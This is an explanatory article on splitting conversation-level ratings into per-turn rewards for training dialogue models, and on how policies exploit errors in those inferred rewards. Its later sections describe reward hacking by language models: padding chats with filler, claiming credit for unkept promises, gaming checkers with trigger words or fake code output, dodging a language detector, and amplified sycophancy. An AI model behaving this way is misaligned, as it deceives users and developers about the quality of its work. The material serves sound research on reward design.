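# How policies exploit errors in turn rewards inferred from conversation-level labels

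## How a conversation score becomes a reward for each turn

Chat assistants are language models, and developers usually finish their training with reinforcement learning. The model writes replies, some procedure scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring replies more likely. This is straightforward for a single question and answer. Conversations are harder because the score often comes only once, at the end. For example, a customer rates a support chat 8 out of 10, or a program checks whether the assistant booked the right flight. Some developers prefer a reward for each message, so they divide this score among the messages. The resulting rewards are estimates that can have systematic errors, and a model trained on them can learn to write the kinds of messages whose estimated rewards are too high.

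The language model in training is the *policy*, usually written $\pi$. It takes the dialogue so far and gives a probability to each possible next message. A *turn* is one message by the assistant, together with the history it answers. The *conversation score*, $R$, is the single label on the whole dialogue. *Improving Dialogue Agents by Decomposing One Global Explicit Annotation* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2024) writes the history before turn $t$ as $s_t$ and the reply as $a_t$, and the formulas below do the same. The paper used CANDOR, a collection of 1,656 recorded video conversations averaging 31 minutes, and its label was one survey answer about how good or bad a participant had felt. *Aligning Dialogue Agents with Global Feedback* (2025), which uses the same data, puts the average conversation at 159 turns, so there is only one score for about 159 turns.

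### Returns and advantages

The *return* from a turn is the sum of all rewards from that turn to the end of the dialogue:

$$G_t = r_t + r_{t+1} + \dots + r_T$$

The formulas here don't discount later rewards, though textbook versions often do. If the conversation score is the only reward and comes at the end, every turn has the same return, $R$.

A return of 8 means little until one knows what was likely anyway. The *advantage* subtracts that expectation:

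$$A(s,a) = q(s,a) - v(s)$$

Here $v(s)$ is the average return the policy gets from history $s$, and $q(s,a)$ is the average return once it has given reply $a$ there. Suppose customers at some point in a chat go on to leave a 6 on average, and a 7 when the assistant offers a refund. Offering the refund then has an advantage of +1. Policy-gradient methods, the family that developers mostly use for language models, change the model's parameters $\theta$ in the direction

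$$\sum_t \hat{A}_t \,\nabla_\theta \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t)$$

which makes a reply more likely if its estimated advantage $\hat{A}_t$ is positive and less likely if it is negative.

Nobody knows the true advantage, and the two standard algorithms estimate it differently. PPO (proximal policy optimisation), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, typically relies on a second network, the critic, that forecasts the return from each history. The algorithm compares what happened with the forecast. It also clips each update, so that moving a reply's probability more than about 20 percent from its old value brings no further gain. GRPO (group-relative policy optimisation), from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), does without the critic, which *TSR* (2026) describes as potentially expensive and unstable to train. It samples a group of outputs for the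 same prompt, 64 of them in the original work, and grades them on a curve:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \bar{R}}{\sigma_R}$$

Here $\bar{R}$ is the average score in the group and $\sigma_R$ is the standard deviation of those scores. If four support chats start from the same complaint and end with ratings of 8, 8, 4 and 4, the mean is 6 and the standard deviation is 2, so the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1.

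### What a sparse reward tells each turn

Training on the conversation score alone is called *sparse reward*, and training on a separate reward for each turn is called *dense reward*. In GRPO, even a sparse reward gives early turns a signal, because the algorithm attaches $\hat{A}_i$ to every token the model wrote in dialogue $i$. *PBSD* (2026) writes out the update turn by turn, and the same $A_i$ multiplies every turn's term. This is called *broadcast credit*. In a chat rated 8, the greeting, the question, the fix and the goodbye all receive +1.

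Broadcast credit does not distinguish good turns from bad ones. *When Credit Turns Against Tools* (2026) gives the example of a model that calls external programs while it reasons. Training reinforces a successful call in a run that ends with the right answer and discourages the same call in a run that ends with the wrong one, even if the mistake came later. Over many runs, most of these errors cancel, because a reply that has no effect on the score appears in both good and bad dialogues. Broadcast credit is therefore mostly noisy rather than biased, although implementation details can introduce bias, for instance when the averaging gives longer runs more weight.

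*On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) criticizes GRPO more harshly, calling it "inherently a single-turn method". The group mean estimates only the value of the opening state, while the true advantage at turn $t$ requires the value of the history at turn $t$. The paper describes this mismatch as a bias that grows along the dialogue. That criticism is fair for the advantage estimate, but it is less clear that the mismatch pushes learning in the wrong direction. The missing quantity, $v(s_t) - v(s_0)$, depends on the history and not on the reply, so it adds variance to the policy gradient without changing its average.

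If a dialogue has 100 assistant turns that each push the score up or down independently and by similar amounts, about 99 percent of the variance in the credit that any one turn receives comes from the other 99 turns. Learning still works in principle, but it needs a great many rated dialogues. *RUDDER* (Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues, 2018) shows that delayed rewards produce high variance in methods that average complete returns, while methods that pass value estimates back one step at a time need a number of updates that grows exponentially with the delay. In *Learning Guidance Rewards with Trajectory-space Smoothing* (Gangwani, Zhou and Peng, 2020), a standard algorithm did steadily worse on two simulated locomotion tasks as the reward delay grew. Neither paper tested language models, which start reinforcement learning already able to hold a conversation, so the size of the problem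 may differ for them. Dense rewards, which score each turn separately, are still appealing because a correct reward for one turn would exclude the effects of the other 99.

### Four ways to split the score

*Redistribution* is any procedure that turns the conversation score into one number per turn, called the *inferred turn reward*. An invented support chat shows how much these procedures can differ. A customer writes that a parcel has not arrived. The assistant apologises and offers to help (turn 1), asks for the order number and current address (turn 2), finds that the parcel went to an old address and sends a replacement (turn 3), gives a delivery date and explains how to change the stored address (turn 4), then sums up and says goodbye (turn 5). The customer rates the conversation 8 out of 10. The numbers in the table are also invented, but each column follows the rules of its procedure.

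| Turn | Even split | Least squares | Forecast differences | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Apology | 1.6 | 0.9 | 6.2 | 0.5 |
| 2. Question | 1.6 | 0.8 | −0.6 | 0.0 |
| 3. Replacement | 1.6 | 2.9 | 1.8 | 5.0 |
| 4. Explanation | 1.6 | 1.5 | 0.2 | 1.5 |
| 5. Summary and goodbye | 1.6 | 1.7 | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| Left over | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.0 |

The even split comes from Gangwani and colleagues, whose method has the name IRCR (iterative relative credit refinement). The reward for giving reply $a$ after history $s$ is the average score of all dialogues $\tau$ that contain this pair:

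$$\hat{r}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_\tau\left[R(\tau) \mid (s,a) \in \tau\right]$$

The table divides each score by the number of turns so that the column adds up to 8, whereas the original method does not divide and rescales scores to between 0 and 1. In conversation, the same history and reply rarely occur together twice, so the average usually covers a single dialogue, and every turn in it gets the same number. A network trained on these numbers will still average over similar histories and replies, and Gangwani and colleagues rely on this generalisation in their larger tasks. The network's output for a reply is roughly the mean score of dialogues in which similar replies occur. This is a correlation, so a reply that mostly appears in easy conversations will get their high scores.

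Least-squares fitting looks for a reward function whose values, summed over the turns, reproduce the score:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_\tau\left[\Big(R(\tau) - \sum_t \hat{r}_\theta(s_t,a_t)\Big)^2\right]$$

All the information about individual turns comes from comparing dialogues. If two chats are alike except that one lacks the closing summary, and they score 8 and 6.3, the fit assigns the summary a reward of 1.7. The comparison doesn't show whether the summary pleased the customer or whether assistants tend to write summaries when a chat has already gone well. There is also far too little data to determine how to divide each score among its turns. Ren, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Long-Term Reward Redistribution via Randomized Return Decomposition*, call the problem "ill-posed", since there are many more turns than scores. If every chat in the data opens with an apology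 and ends with a goodbye, only the sum of those two rewards affects the fit, so 0.9 and 1.7 fit the scores exactly as well as 2.6 and 0.

Their own method, RRD (randomised return decomposition), predicts the score from a random subset of $K$ turns out of $T$ and scales the result up by $T/K$. The aim was to save computation on long episodes, but the sampling has a second effect. Ren and colleagues prove that it equals ordinary least squares plus a penalty on the variance of the turn rewards within a dialogue, with weight

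$$T^2 \cdot \frac{1}{K}\left(1 - \frac{K-1}{T-1}\right)$$

In a five-turn chat, the factor after $T^2$ is 1 for $K=1$, 0.375 for $K=2$ and 0 for $K=5$. Smaller subsets therefore pull the rewards more strongly towards an even split, and with $K=1$ and dialogues of equal length the method reduces to IRCR up to scale. Lee and colleagues saw a similar effect on CANDOR, where the rewards they fitted with RRD alone varied little from turn to turn and often settled near the mean.

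RUDDER works from forecasts. A recurrent network reads the dialogue and predicts the final score after every turn, and each turn's reward is the amount by which the forecast $g$ moved:

$$r_t = g_t - g_{t-1}$$

In the parcel chat, the forecast might be 6.0 after the customer's complaint, then 6.2, 5.6, 7.4, 7.6 and 7.9 after the five replies. Because the rewards have to add up to the score, the first turn receives the whole first forecast of 6.2, although only 0.2 of it relates to the apology. A correction of 0.1 at the end makes the rewards sum exactly to the score. Arjona-Medina and colleagues prove that when this holds for every dialogue, the best policy for maximising the total reward is the same as before, however poorly the score is split between turns.

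Turn 2 scores poorly in this column because the customer's answer to it first becomes available to the network in the forecast made after turn 3. A perfect forecaster would have predicted a useful answer as soon as the assistant asked its question, and would have credited turn 2 for it. A mediocre one gives a low forecast after turn 2 because the chat is still unresolved, then a higher one after turn 3, once the order number has appeared, so turn 3 gets the credit for the increase.

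The newest approach is to ask a language model. *Aligning Dialogue Agents with Global Feedback* gives OpenAI's o3-mini the full transcript and the final score, and instructs it to spread the score over one speaker's messages. Each message may get a positive, negative or zero share, and the shares must sum to the score. The prompt is the only thing enforcing that sum. Yu, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *SOTOPIA-RL*, who train models for negotiation and other social tasks, drop the sum altogether. Their labelling model, GPT-4o, gives each message an attribution between 0 and 1, and the reward is

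$$r_t = R \cdot \alpha_t, \qquad \alpha_t \in [0,1]$$

Attributions of 0.2, 0.5, 1.0, 0.6 and 0.4 for the parcel chat would give rewards of 1.6, 4.0, 8.0, 4.8 and 3.2, which add up to 21.6. The full method repeats this for several qualities, such as progress towards the goal and care for the relationship, then normalises the results and averages them.

Yu and colleagues report that labels from different language models correlate at above 0.7, and they take this as a sign of reliability. The correlation shows that the labels are reproducible but not that they are correct, since labels from models with a shared bias toward warm, tidy messages would also correlate.

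The four columns assign the question in turn 2 rewards of 1.6, 0.8, −0.6 and 0. The chat and its rating are the same in each column, so even the sign of the reward depends on the accounting method. The *attribution error* is the gap between a turn's inferred reward and its real contribution to the conversation score. The natural measure of that contribution is the advantage, which is how far the expected score moved because the policy gave this reply instead of its usual one. A single transcript doesn't contain the advantage, and estimating it would require restarting the chat from the same point many times with different replies and collecting the ratings.

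### The turn reward model

During training the policy keeps writing new replies that no customer has rated, so something has to score them on the spot. That is the job of the *turn reward model*, which takes the history and the reply and predicts the inferred turn reward. In least-squares methods the fitted function already does this. With the other procedures, developers usually compute the split first and then fit a model to it by minimising

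$$\mathbb{E}\left[\big(r_t - r_\theta(s_t,a_t)\big)^2\right]$$

The reward model can be small. Lee and colleagues added a few layers to BART, an older and fairly small language model, and trained those layers on about 30,000 pairs of history and reply. They then used this reward model to train Llama 2 with PPO on about 100,000 more pairs.

The turn reward model receives less information than the splitting procedure used. In *Aligning Dialogue Agents with Global Feedback*, o3-mini receives the whole conversation and, in one version, descriptions of the listener's smiles, gaze and tone of voice. The turn reward model receives only the text up to the reply in question. Yu and colleagues create the same gap on purpose. They argue that a message's value often depends on how the conversation continues, and they found that labels made with hindsight trained a better policy than labels made from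 the history alone.

Distillation removes the random part of the attribution error but keeps the systematic part. A model trained on squared error does best by predicting the average label for a given history and reply. If a sensible question happened to annoy one customer, that customer's label has little effect on an average that includes a thousand others. But an error that regularly accompanies a recognisable kind of reply remains in the average. If the splitting procedure tends to give warm closings too much credit, the average label for a warm closing is too high, and the turn reward model learns to predict that inflated value.

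The remaining choice is how to train the policy on these rewards. Lee and colleagues and Yu and colleagues both use *turn-by-turn optimisation*, which trains each reply on its own reward and ignores the rewards for later turns. The step-by-step version of GRPO in *DeepSeekMath* instead credits each token with the sum of the normalised rewards for its own step and all later steps. Doing the same with the turns of a conversation is *whole-dialogue optimisation*. Under turn-by-turn optimisation, turn 2 gets credit for what it makes possible in turn 3 only if the turn reward model has already included that in turn 2's reward.

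### What counts as exploitation

*Exploitation*, or reward hacking, means raising the training reward without improving the quality it is meant to measure, or while making that quality worse. Ren and colleagues describe the familiar form, in which an agent finds a shortcut that satisfies a hand-written objective but departs from what the designer wanted. They offer learned rewards as a way around this problem, but a learned reward can also contain shortcuts. Arjona-Medina and colleagues concede that redistribution "may introduce disturbing spurious reward signals".

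A policy can exploit the conversation score itself, for example by flattering customers into leaving a 9, and sparse training does not prevent this. Dividing the score among turns makes a second exploit possible, in which the inferred turn rewards rise while the conversation score stays the same or falls. In the least-squares column of the parcel chat, summing up gets a reward of 1.7. If the turn reward model gives summaries that much in general, a policy could collect it by summing up in every message, even before anything has been settled. This prediction is based on the arithmetic, not on a training run. A policy trained on the conversation score alone would gain nothing from the habit unless customers rated such chats higher.

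Yu and colleagues define reward hacking more narrowly, as an improvement that holds only with one conversation partner or one evaluator, or that disappears with human judges. They checked their policy against five partner models and five evaluator models. This is a reasonable test of whether the finished conversations got better, but it can miss a policy that improved overall while also learning a few behaviors whose turn rewards were too high. Detecting those behaviors would require tracking the inferred turn rewards and the scores of new, complete conversations over the same training run, and looking for the point where they diverge.

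## When an attribution error changes what the policy learns

Even a large attribution error can be harmless. Suppose a redistribution moves 3 of the parcel chat's 8 points from the replacement to the goodbye, even though the goodbye didn't contribute to the score. The chat still totals 8, so a policy that learns from totals will learn the same thing. Errors matter when training doesn't use totals, or when the totals don't match the conversation score.

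### When errors cancel

The guarantee Arjona-Medina and colleagues prove for RUDDER depends on *return equivalence*, which means that every policy has the same expected total reward before and after redistribution, so the ranking of policies doesn't change. A redistribution meets this condition if its turn rewards sum to the conversation score in every dialogue that any policy could produce, including those not in the logs.

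The same reasoning applies to a single reply. Under whole-dialogue optimisation, the return from turn $t$ is

$$G_t = R - (r_1 + \dots + r_{t-1})$$

If the rewards for earlier turns can no longer change when the policy chooses its reply at turn $t$, they lower the return of every candidate reply by the same amount. The advantage compares these replies with each other, so it is the same as under sparse reward.

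Some redistributions don't meet that condition. Forecast differences depend only on the conversation so far, so the rewards for past turns are final. But a language model that splits the score after reading the whole transcript can move credit between early and late turns. Suppose that if the goodbye is warm, the model shifts 2 points to it from the replacement. The total is 8 either way and the best policy is the same, but the return from the last turn onwards is 2 points higher for a warm goodbye than for a plain one. An algorithm that counts only rewards from the current turn onwards will still push the policy towards warm goodbyes.

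Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved a related result about bonuses that a developer adds to the existing reward. Their method, potential-based shaping, needs a *potential* $\Phi$, which is any function that assigns a number to each state. In a chat, it could estimate how close the problem is to a solution. The bonus for moving from one state to the next is

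$$F(s_t, s_{t+1}) = \gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount on later rewards, or 1 if there is no discounting. Suppose the potential is 0.2 after the complaint, 0.5 once the customer gives the order number, 0.9 after the replacement and 0 when the chat ends. The bonuses are +0.3, +0.4 and −0.9, and they sum to −0.2. Any other route from the same complaint to the end of a chat also sums to −0.2, because each intermediate potential enters once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. The bonus therefore cannot change which policy is best.

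The cancellation prevents a well-known failure in which an agent goes in loops to collect the same bonus repeatedly. In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm saw this happen when they gave an agent a reasonable-looking bonus for learning to ride a bicycle towards a goal. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, explains that under potential-based shaping, individual steps around a loop can still earn positive bonuses, but the bonuses add up to zero over the complete loop. The theorem's converse is that, among bonuses that depend only on the transition, only potential-based ones are safe in every environment, apart from rescaling the reward. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) later characterised the full set of reward changes that preserve the best policies.

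The potential must be zero at the end of the chat. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that a non-zero final potential biases the total, because each bonus cancels in the following step and the last one has no following step. If the potential in the example stayed at 0.9 when the chat closed, the bonuses would sum to +0.7. The policy could then gain by closing chats at promising moments, before the customer could report that the fix didn't work.

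Forecast differences have the same form as these bonuses, with the forecast as the potential. Shaping adds the bonuses to the original score, while redistribution replaces the score. Arjona-Medina and colleagues see keeping the original score as a weakness of shaping, since that score is still delayed and learning can still be very slow. But if a developer replaces the score with forecast differences and leaves out the final correction, the total is the forecaster's last prediction instead of the customer's rating, and the policy learns to raise that prediction.

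Both guarantees concern which policy is best, but training may never reach that policy in practice. Bahrpeyma cites a 2025 experiment by Müller and Kudenko in which adding a constant to the potential improved learning in deep networks, although in theory it makes no difference.

### Replies that pay off later

Lee et al. and Yu et al. trained their dialogue models turn by turn, so return equivalence doesn't protect those models from attribution errors. Suppose a customer wants a replacement but hasn't said where to send it. The assistant can ask for the address or guess that the stored one is right. The rewards below are invented.

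| First reply | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for the address | −0.1 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| Guess the address | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 |

Asking earns 0.4 more reward than guessing over the whole dialogue. If the policy currently asks half the time, whole-dialogue optimisation gives asking an advantage of +0.2 and guessing −0.2. Turn-by-turn optimisation uses only the rewards for turn 1, which average 0.1, so asking gets −0.2 and guessing gets +0.2. The policy therefore learns to guess, even though the turn rewards sum exactly to the dialogue's reward.

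Arjona-Medina and colleagues prove that turn-by-turn optimisation works when the expected reward for a turn equals the change in $q$, the expected final score, from one reply to the next. Expected future rewards are then zero, so comparing immediate rewards gives the true advantage. In the example, turn 1 would earn 0.9 for asking and 0.5 for guessing, and turn 2 would earn nothing on average.

These values are correct for only one policy. An early version of the assistant might ask for the address and then ignore the answer, so asking leads to an average score of 0.4. The correct turn reward would then favour guessing. Once the assistant has learned to use the answer, asking is worth 0.9, but a turn reward model fitted to the early chats will still rank it below guessing. Arjona-Medina and colleagues avoid this problem by revising the redistribution as the policy learns, but a developer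 who fits the turn reward model once and then freezes it does not.

### Dialogues outside the log

Optimising over the whole dialogue fixes the error in the asking example, but it still needs the turn rewards to sum to the dialogue's score. Developers can only check the sum on dialogues that already have a score, and training produces new dialogues without scores.

In the parcel chat, the least-squares fit could not distinguish rewards of 0.9 and 1.7 for the apology and goodbye from rewards of 2.6 and 0. If the policy now drops the apology and says goodbye twice, the two goodbyes earn 3.4 under the first pair of rewards, compared with 2.6 for the original messages, and the policy learns the new habit. Under the second pair, they earn nothing, and the policy avoids it. More data from the same assistants would not show which pair is right, because these assistants never send one message without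 the other.

Some evidence suggests that scoring errors change as a policy trains. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviewed 58 studies of faulty automatic scoring, mostly in maths and programming. In one, a weak language-model judge scored medical answers against a list of criteria. The share of newly credited criteria that the judge credited wrongly grew from 39 to 65 percent during training. A stronger judge showed no such trend. In a separate comparison without reinforcement learning, a checker correctly rejected 68 percent of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17 percent of a strong model's. None of this involved inferred turn rewards, but a turn reward model faces the same shift when the policy starts writing messages unlike those in the log.

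### Turns that pay for themselves

The policy also controls how many turns a conversation has. Suppose a conversation is scored from 0 to 1, and its three useful turns earn 0.8 in total. If the turn reward model gives +0.1 to a filler message such as "Just checking that everything is clear so far!", five of these raise the total to 1.3, above the maximum score of 1. The numbers are again invented, but the problem arises with any reward that stays positive when the policy repeats the message.

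Whole-dialogue optimisation makes this worse. When each reply is credited only with its own reward, the policy gains from sending filler only if the filler scores higher than the useful reply it replaces. But if replies are also credited with later rewards, the policy can send the filler first and the useful reply one turn later, and collect both rewards. Filler then raises the total whenever its own reward is positive and it doesn't reduce the rewards that follow. A developer who switches to whole-dialogue optimisation to preserve clarifying questions may therefore create an incentive to pad.

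The step-by-step version of GRPO can reverse this incentive because it subtracts the mean reward from each turn's reward before adding them up. If the average turn earns 0.2, the filler's 0.1 becomes negative, and every extra filler lowers the total. Useful turns that earn less than average also lower it, which favours short conversations.

The closest evidence comes from mathematics. In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) trained language models using a separate model that scored each step of a solution. When each step's credit was the sum of its own and all later step rewards, training collapsed almost immediately. The opening steps, which think about the problem, scored well and incorrect solution steps scored badly, so the model learned to write the opening steps and stop. They argue that summing lets a solution's value grow with its number of steps, the same principle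 as in the filler example, but they did not see padding. In two other failures, the model wrote solutions with one step or none, and they changed how they subtracted the baseline to avoid the single-step failure. The comparable predictions for a support assistant are that it would discuss the problem at length and never commit to a fix, or would end the chat as early as possible. Padding is also a prediction for dialogue.

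### Averages over someone else's follow-up

The average label that the turn reward model learns to predict also reflects what the logged assistants did next.

Consider the message "I'll check with the warehouse and come back to you." Say the labels, made with hindsight, were 0.6 when the assistant really checked and −0.3 when it didn't. If logged assistants checked 90 percent of the time, the average is

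$$0.9 \times 0.6 + 0.1 \times (-0.3) = 0.51$$

A policy that makes this promise and never checks still receives 0.51 for it, although a fresh hindsight label would be −0.3. Averaging only adds noise as long as the new policy keeps its promises as often as the logged assistants did. If it keeps them less often, it receives credit for their follow-through. Whole-dialogue optimisation would correct this only if the rewards for later turns fell by enough to cancel the unearned credit, and a model that scores each turn separately does not ensure that.

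### Random and systematic errors

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes *random* from *systematic* reward errors. For a given true reward, a random error is independent of both the prompt and the reply, while a systematic error depends on them, for example on whether the reply contains a certain word. A policy can learn to exploit that systematic error by producing the word, but it can't learn to exploit random errors because they don't depend on what it writes.

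For rewards of 0 or 1, Gupta and Joshi give a formula for the effect of random errors. If $\rho^+$ is the rate at which the checker accepts wrong answers and $\rho^-$ the rate at which it rejects right ones, an answer with true reward $r^*$ receives on average

$$\rho^+ + (1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-)\, r^*$$

If 10 percent of wrong answers are rewarded and 20 percent of right answers are not, right answers earn 0.8 on average and wrong answers earn 0.1. The gap shrinks from 1 to 0.7, so the policy learns more slowly but in the same direction. Training results are broadly consistent with this. In one study in the review, a model reached 72.0 percent on a maths benchmark after researchers flipped the rewards for 40 percent of the questions, compared with 75.9 percent with clean rewards. Random errors can do more harm, though. A different model collapsed at an error rate of 30 percent, and noise can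 lower the final result when the training budget is fixed.

Some systematic errors are also harmless. If a turn reward model scores every possible reply to an easy complaint too high by the same amount, the ranking of those replies doesn't change. Turn-by-turn optimisation with a baseline for each history removes this error completely. The error can matter under whole-dialogue optimisation, because an earlier message could steer the chat towards the easy complaint and its inflated scores.

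Egashira and colleagues tested errors that a policy can trigger by training two language models to add and subtract decimals, using a checker whose mistakes they controlled. In one run, the checker accepted any answer that contained the word "Certainly". The model began its answers with the word but still mostly reasoned correctly. In another run, the checker accepted any answer that contained "python", and the model began to write imitation code followed by an arbitrary number presented as the code's output. Gupta and Joshi report that the first model levelled off at 64.3 percent correct and the second ended at 0.6 percent, compared with 85.6 percent under a checker without these errors.

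To explain the difference, Egashira and colleagues calculate the average true advantage of the replies that contain a trigger $t$:

$$C(t) = \frac{1}{|S_t|}\sum_{y_i \in S_t} A^*(y_i)$$

$S_t$ is the set of these replies, and $A^*$ is the advantage that a perfect checker would give. If a trigger is common at the start and its replies tend to be worse than average, training collapses. If its replies tend to be better than average, accuracy rises and then stalls. A rare trigger with bad replies usually disappears before the policy can exploit it.

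The overall error rate was a poor predictor of the results. In one experiment, the checker accepted answers within a margin on either side of the correct value. Accepting answers on only one side halved the accepted range and reduced the number of errors at the start, but the results were worse, probably because the model learned to consistently overestimate or underestimate.

Policies also learned to avoid being under-rewarded. When the checker rejected every answer in English, one model switched to Chinese, and the other inserted repetitive English words that fooled the language detector. Both then improved at arithmetic, because a correct answer in another form could still earn the reward. If a turn reward model always under-rewards a useful kind of message, there may be no other form that earns the reward, and the policy can then only drop that kind of message.

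These results don't transfer directly to dialogue. A reward of 0 or 1 stops providing a signal once every answer earns 1, which is why accuracy stalled. Inferred turn rewards vary continuously and can add up over many turns, so a policy may gain from an error for longer.

### How a small overpayment changes a habit

Developers often limit how far training can move a policy by penalising its distance from a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the model before reinforcement learning. The penalty uses the KL divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, and its weight is $\beta$:

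$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_\pi[r] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The policy that solves this exactly is

$$\pi^*(a \mid s) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)\, e^{r(s,a)/\beta}$$

Now suppose there are only two kinds of reply, one with a certain habit and one without, and that they are equally good but the turn reward model overpays the habit by $\delta$. If the reference policy shows the habit with probability $p_0$ and the trained policy with probability $p$, setting the derivative of the objective to zero gives

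$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \ln\frac{p_0}{1-p_0} + \frac{\delta}{\beta}$$

Training therefore multiplies the odds of the habit by $e^{\delta/\beta}$. With an excess reward of $\delta = 0.2$ and $\beta = 0.05$, the factor is $e^4$, or about 55. If the habit starts in 5 percent of replies, its odds rise from 1 to 19 to about 2.9 to 1, so it appears in about 74 percent of replies after training. The values in the table are illustrative.

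| Share before training | Overpayment | $\beta$ | Share after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.2 | 0.05 | 74% |
| 5% | 0.1 | 0.05 | 28% |
| 5% | 0.2 | 0.02 | 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 0.2 | 0.05 | 5% |
| 50% | −0.2 | 0.05 | 2% |

The size of the error relative to $\beta$ matters more than its size alone. The habit's starting share matters too, and a habit the reference policy never shows cannot grow. The last row shows the reverse case, in which a reward that is too low almost eliminates a habit that half of all replies had at first.

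If the habit lowers the score, $\delta$ should be the excess reward minus that damage. A habit that lowers the score by 0.3 and receives 0.2 too much reward will still decline. One that lowers the score by 0.1 and receives the same excess has a net gain of 0.1, so it rises from 5 to 28 percent even though it makes conversations worse.

If turns are independent, 23 percent of five-turn chats contain the habit at least once when it appears in 5 percent of turns, and 99.9 percent do when it appears in 74 percent of turns.

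*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) derives a more general version in which rewards vary within each kind of reply. The comparison is then between the averages of $e^{r/\beta}$ for the two kinds. This average heavily weights the highest rewards, so a habit that earns less than the alternative on average can still spread if a few instances earn far more. A turn reward model with a small average error could therefore do considerable damage through rare, extreme mistakes.

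They tested the direction of the effect on prompts in which a user expresses a false belief. For each prompt, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, then scored them with public reward models. On roughly 30 to 40 percent of the prompts, the replies that agreed scored higher on average. They then generated several new replies to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. As they increased the number of replies to choose from, the kept reply agreed with the user more often on prompts where agreement had scored higher, and less often on the others. This supports the predicted direction, but selecting among finished replies isn't reinforcement learning, and the reward models scored whole replies, whereas the rewards at issue here are inferred for individual turns of a conversation.

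The formula also assumes that training reaches the optimum. A short run will stop before the policy shows the over-rewarded habit 74 percent of the time. Without a KL penalty, the optimal policy shows the habit every time.

### Reward hacking and overoptimisation

Inferred turn rewards are a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in for what the developer wants. Gupta and Joshi summarise two older results. The first is that a policy can hack a proxy that isn't equivalent to the true reward. The second is that enough optimisation against a learned proxy eventually leads to *overoptimisation*, where the proxy keeps rising after the true quality has stopped improving or begun to fall. Gao, Schulman and Hilton derived scaling laws for overoptimisation in 2023, using reward models that score whole replies.

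This older work explains why losing return equivalence matters, but it doesn't identify which errors a policy will exploit. Studies from 2025 and 2026 have more mixed results. In one that Gupta and Joshi review, researchers trained a policy on rewards for individual reasoning steps. When they rephrased its answers, 43 percent of the reward it had gained disappeared, so much of the apparent progress was in the wording. In another study, incomplete software tests accepted some incorrect programs. Training reward rose by 8.4 points while accuracy on separate tests hardly changed. But the share of wrongly accepted programs didn't grow over 800 training steps, so the policy benefited from the errors without learning to produce more of them.

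Of the 46 studies in the review that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model, and most of the tasks were mathematical, so these studies are weak evidence about how quickly a conversational policy would find a message that gets too much reward. The speed varied even within one study, which planted eight biases in a language-model judge. Policies began to exploit six of them after 68 to 478 training steps and did not exploit the other two. Biases less related to the task took longer to exploit.

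## Closings, summaries and early agreement that receive too much credit

Goodbyes, recaps and agreement appear mostly in conversations that went well, so redistributing a conversation-level reward across turns can credit them with results they did not cause. A policy can exploit this kind of error only if it can write the messages that trigger it, and these messages are easy to write and fit almost any conversation.

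### Goodbyes follow success

A customer whose replacement parcel is on its way says thank you, and the assistant wishes them a lovely weekend. Customers who have given up leave without a goodbye, so warm goodbyes in the logs are associated with success and can be mistaken for a cause of it when they are a result.

Suppose a company has 100 logged chats and the assistant solved the problem in half of them. Customers rate every solved chat 8 and every unsolved chat 4, regardless of how the assistant says goodbye. The assistant said a warm goodbye in 40 of the solved chats but only 10 of the unsolved ones. Chats with a warm goodbye therefore average 7.2, and chats without one average 4.8. A method that attributes this difference to the goodbye gives it 2.4 points too much credit.

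A perfect turn reward model would avoid this mistake with a text-based assistant, because it receives the same history the assistant used to choose its goodbye. It would compare solved chats with other solved chats and find that the goodbye made no difference. But a small model may fail to tell from a long technical exchange whether the problem was solved, while a goodbye is easy to recognise. Human speakers may also have known things that aren't in the text, as in CANDOR's video calls. If warm goodbyes after a failure are rare in the logs, the model has to estimate their value mostly from goodbyes that followed a success, and a policy in training can produce this rare combination.

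### How each procedure treats the goodbye

The even split is the most vulnerable to this error. When each turn is given the whole conversation's score, as in IRCR, a network that recognises goodbyes but makes poor use of the conversation history predicts 7.2 for a warm goodbye. It predicts only the overall average, 6.0, for an opening apology that appears in every chat.

Least-squares fitting can assign credit correctly when the reward function recognises every turn that solves a problem. The scores in the example then fit perfectly with 4 points for the solution and nothing for the goodbye. But solutions come in many different wordings. Suppose the function recognises only half of them, and warm goodbyes are equally common after recognised and unrecognised solutions. The best fit then gives 1.9 points to a recognised solution and 1.8 to a warm goodbye, because the goodbye is evidence of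 solutions that the function missed. RRD should make this worse, because its random subsets sometimes leave out the solution and keep the goodbye, which is then the best remaining evidence of the score.

With forecast differences, the timing of the customer's "thanks" matters. In the parcel chat, the forecast rose from 7.6 after the explanation to 7.9 after the goodbye, so the goodbye earned 0.3. Suppose the customer wrote "Perfect, thank you!" in between, and that a forecast made at that moment would have been 7.85. The goodbye's reward then has two parts:

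$$r_5 = \underbrace{(7.85 - 7.6)}_{\text{customer's thanks}} + \underbrace{(7.9 - 7.85)}_{\text{goodbye}}$$

Only 0.05 of the 0.3 comes from the goodbye. The rest is a reaction to the explanation. A developer can correct this by forecasting just before each assistant message and paying each reply the change up to the next such forecast, which includes the customer's answer:

$$r_t = g(s_{t+1}) - g(s_t)$$

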